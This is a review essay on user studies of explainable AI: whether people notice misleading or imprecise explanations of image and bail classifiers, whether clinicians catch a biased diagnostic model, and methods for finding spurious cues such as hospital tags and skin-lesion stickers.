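Müller's (2025) study of explainable AI (XAI), *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people distinguish harmful from harmless imprecision in an explanation. Thirty-three participants looked at 60 photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a decision, supposedly from an AI system, that the scene was dangerous or not dangerous. Müller had in fact assigned the decisions and put the explanations together by hand.

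Each explanation was a set of five snippets from other photographs, with a caption saying that this was what the AI had seen. Müller called such a set a concept. The table shows the sets for a person walking on the tracks, with the average ratings for each kind of concept across all the scenes:

| Kind of concept | What the five snippets showed | Mean rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
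| Generalisation | People on tracks, some walking and some standing | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants first said whether the decision was correct. They then saw the concept, rated how well the AI had done its job, wrote a short label for the concept and explained their rating.

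Participants caught the error that mattered most. The danger depends mainly on where a person is, and ratings fell sharply when the snippets got this wrong. But Müller had also expected participants to rate generalisations as highly as precise concepts, because a system that treats walking and standing on the tracks alike seems to have learned what makes the scene dangerous. Generalisations scored eight points lower than precise concepts, and no better than snippets with the wrong action, even though the wrong actions suggested that the system mistook walking for standing every time.

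Many participants may not have noticed what the people in the snippets were doing. Of their labels for precise concepts, 94% mentioned the relation to the tracks, but only 56% mentioned the action. For generalisations and wrong actions, fewer than 40% of labels mentioned an action. Participants also complained that the snippets in a set differed too much, but never that a concept was too precise. They may have assumed that the system was supposed to find pictures as similar as possible. If so, five people standing would look better to them than a mixture.

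Rejecting a concept is also easier than working out what is wrong with it. Only 42% of the labels for irrelevant concepts mentioned the clothing or other surface feature the snippets shared. Some participants just wrote "person" or "man".

The decision itself also had a large effect on the ratings:

| Participant's view of the decision | AI's decision | Precise concept | Irrelevant concept |
|---|---|---|---|
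| Correct | Dangerous | 90.8 | 44.3 |
| Correct | Not dangerous | 86.5 | 50.5 |
| Incorrect | Dangerous | 40.7 | 18.3 |
| Incorrect | Not dangerous | 33.1 | 14.4 |

A correct decision explained by an irrelevant concept scored higher than an incorrect decision explained by a precise one. That is reasonable when judging a single scene, but a system that relies on people's trousers to judge danger will eventually miss someone on the tracks, and a user who gives it credit for correct decisions may not expect this failure.

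### What a simulated system can show

The experiment had no real classifier, so participants could not be right or wrong about how it worked. It shows how people judge explanations, not whether they can find faults in a working system. Making the concepts by hand let Müller give each one a particular kind of error. Real explanations are messier, and Müller doubts that a real system would produce such clear-cut errors.

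The sample was small, but each participant rated twelve scenes with each kind of concept, so the 15-point gap between generalisations and wrong relations is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.8-point gap between generalisations and wrong actions was not statistically significant, though a larger study might find a modest preference for either.

The participants were also novices. Müller cites earlier work in which train drivers watched people's actions and body language, so drivers might have objected more strongly to a wrong action. Because the wrong relations varied from snippet to snippet, it is unclear how people would react to a concept that showed the same wrong position five times.

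*When more precision is worse* (2026) examined a similar question about the backgrounds of scenes. A robust system should recognise an object whatever is behind it, so a concept that also reproduces the background matches the photograph more closely but suggests a worse system. Participants did not seem to care whether the concepts included the background. This gives reason to doubt that users will notice without help when a classifier relies on the background, as when it recognises ducks by the water.

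### Acceptable reasons for an objectionable classifier

Leaving a variable out of an explanation can change what people think of the same classifier. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with 41 law students and a bail classifier that predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. The classifier used race and gender, which the students had said it should not use, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which they had said it should consider.

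Each student saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three explanations of it, and said whether she would trust it enough to put it into use:

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
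| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

The explanations' fidelity was between 97.3% and 98.9%, so readers could not tell from it that two of them were misleading. An explanation can leave out race and still match nearly every decision if other variables act as proxies for it. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most of them still trusted the classifier when the explanation left out race and gender.

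With only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could be just one or two answers. The difference between about 10% and either of those figures is much harder to explain by chance. In their written comments, the students mostly based their decisions on whether race and gender appeared in the list they were shown. This was a sensible test, but the list left out what the classifier used.

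An uninformative explanation can still affect people's judgment. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some participants received uninformative explanations, to check whether having any explanation simply made people pay more attention. These participants predicted the classifier's decisions less well than those who received no explanation.

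Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore several explanations of the bail classifier, using a tool that could show how the classifier treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people can discover what an explanation leaves out if they can ask their own questions. Race is an obvious thing to ask about in a bail case, which probably helped. Few people would think to ask about an unexpected cue, such as a sticker in the corner of an X-ray.

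### A cue that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied such cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to estimate a person's age group from a hand X-ray, after adding a hospital tag to the training X-rays of one age group. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its prediction to that group for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

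The researchers then applied TCAV, the method that fits a direction to a concept and tests how the label responds to it. When they tested for the tag, the scores revealed the fault. When they tested only for parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the faulty classifier from a normal one. Another faulty classifier relied on a blurred background, and the researchers had trouble detecting this with TCAV even when they tested for blur.

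Heat maps often highlighted the tag even when the classifier did not rely on it. An engineer who trusted them could spend time fixing a fault that didn't exist.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated a classifier of dog breeds from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") according to whether they would recommend using it. The researchers warned some of them about possible irrelevant cues and gave the others no warning. The table shows the median ratings:

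| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations worked when people did not know about the cue.

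The explanations may have made people more hesitant about the faulty classifier. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores gave it a median rating one point lower than the normal classifier, while people with no explanation gave both a median of 4. But a company that received a rating of 3 might well go ahead, since 3 is not a rejection. The warning may also have made people more suspicious in general, because among those who saw TCAV scores, the median rating for the normal classifier was also a point lower with the warning than without it.

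*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a computed score that can compare different kinds of explanation, and argues that some may be effective for finding unknown cues. A high score would mean that the explanations contain a trace of the cue, but a person looking through them might still miss it, so its argument doesn't contradict the results of the experiment with people.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnosis

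*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

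The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help, then six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the model was deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes these explanations as heat maps of the X-rays. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and explanations could highlight irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density.

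| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI. The explanations reduced the accuracy lost to the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so their true effect could be slightly harmful or could undo more than half of the loss. Even with explanations, the clinicians did much worse with the biased model than without AI.

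This is only indirect evidence about named categories. To use the heat map, a clinician has to realise that a bright patch over a bone indicates its density, that density is a sign of age, and that the model gives age too much weight. With the explanation "low bone density", she could skip the first step, but the experiment did not test whether this would be enough. Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates.

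Other medical studies also found little added benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

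In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestions strongly influenced them, but adding a simple explanation of which variables mattered did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not match how much the explanations had affected their prescriptions. A hospital should therefore test explanations on faulty predictions instead of relying on how useful its doctors find them.

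### Cases in which people found the bias

People can find a bias when they have some idea of what to look for and the explanation includes a term for it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) describes earlier work in which people chose concepts to remove from a model. Their choices worked better than random removal and nearly as well as retraining the model on new data. Furby treats this result as evidence that concept explanations help people understand a model's bias, but found no earlier studies that tested concept bottleneck models in real-world tasks.

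Participants in such studies may get a lot of help. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the researchers told participants that a classifier might recognise wolves by the snow around them. They also said they had put some possibly irrelevant concepts on a list of concepts, and asked participants to mark any that seemed irrelevant. Someone who finds "snow" on such a list can easily see that it isn't part of a wolf, but a clinician using a biased model has no list and doesn't know that anything is wrong.

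Adebayo and colleagues compared people who had received a warning with people who had not, so their experiment gives the best evidence that a warning matters. Experience of training models did not make up for the lack of a warning. Medical expertise did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment either. Neither experiment tested whether people could learn to spot irrelevant cues by practising on faulty classifiers, which would be more demanding training than a warning or a short introduction.

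Supplying the right concepts is easier than it was in 2022. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts photographs into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It picked out the hospital tag in only 25% of the tested examples and was ineffective for the blurred backgrounds. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a program that generates candidate concepts in words. The researchers applied it to nearly 30,000 photographs of skin, in which coloured stickers tended to appear beside harmless lesions. The program generated concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being given the stickers' names.

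The program's description of the cue helped the researchers reduce the fault, though most of it remained. When they added a sticker to photographs of cancers that the classifier had recognised, it got 74.9% of them wrong. After they filtered out training photographs with stickers and retrained the last stage of the classifier, the figure fell to 59.9%. They used existing labels for the stickers to decide which concepts to filter on, so they still relied on knowing in advance that the stickers were the problem.

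*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes a way to find suspicious concepts without such labels. The method calculates how the classifier's internal signals would change if a small training step corrected its mistakes. Suppose the bird classifier recognises ducks by water. It will miss ducks on lawns, and correcting those mistakes would strengthen the water signal. It will also mistake gulls on ponds for ducks, and correcting those mistakes would weaken the signal. Signals for real features of ducks should show much less of this contrast. The method needs photographs with correct class labels, and it can't find a cue that hasn't caused any mistakes in them.

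Someone still has to decide whether a suspicious cue is irrelevant. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that unusual behaviour can be clinically valid but rarely used, so experts often have to inspect it. A doctor can dismiss an orange sticker at a glance. Low bone density is harder to judge because it can be a sign of age, which does affect the risk of some diseases, though a model may give it too much weight. If the explanation named "low bone density", the doctor would know what to question, but she would need to see how the prediction changed with age to know whether the weight was reasonable.
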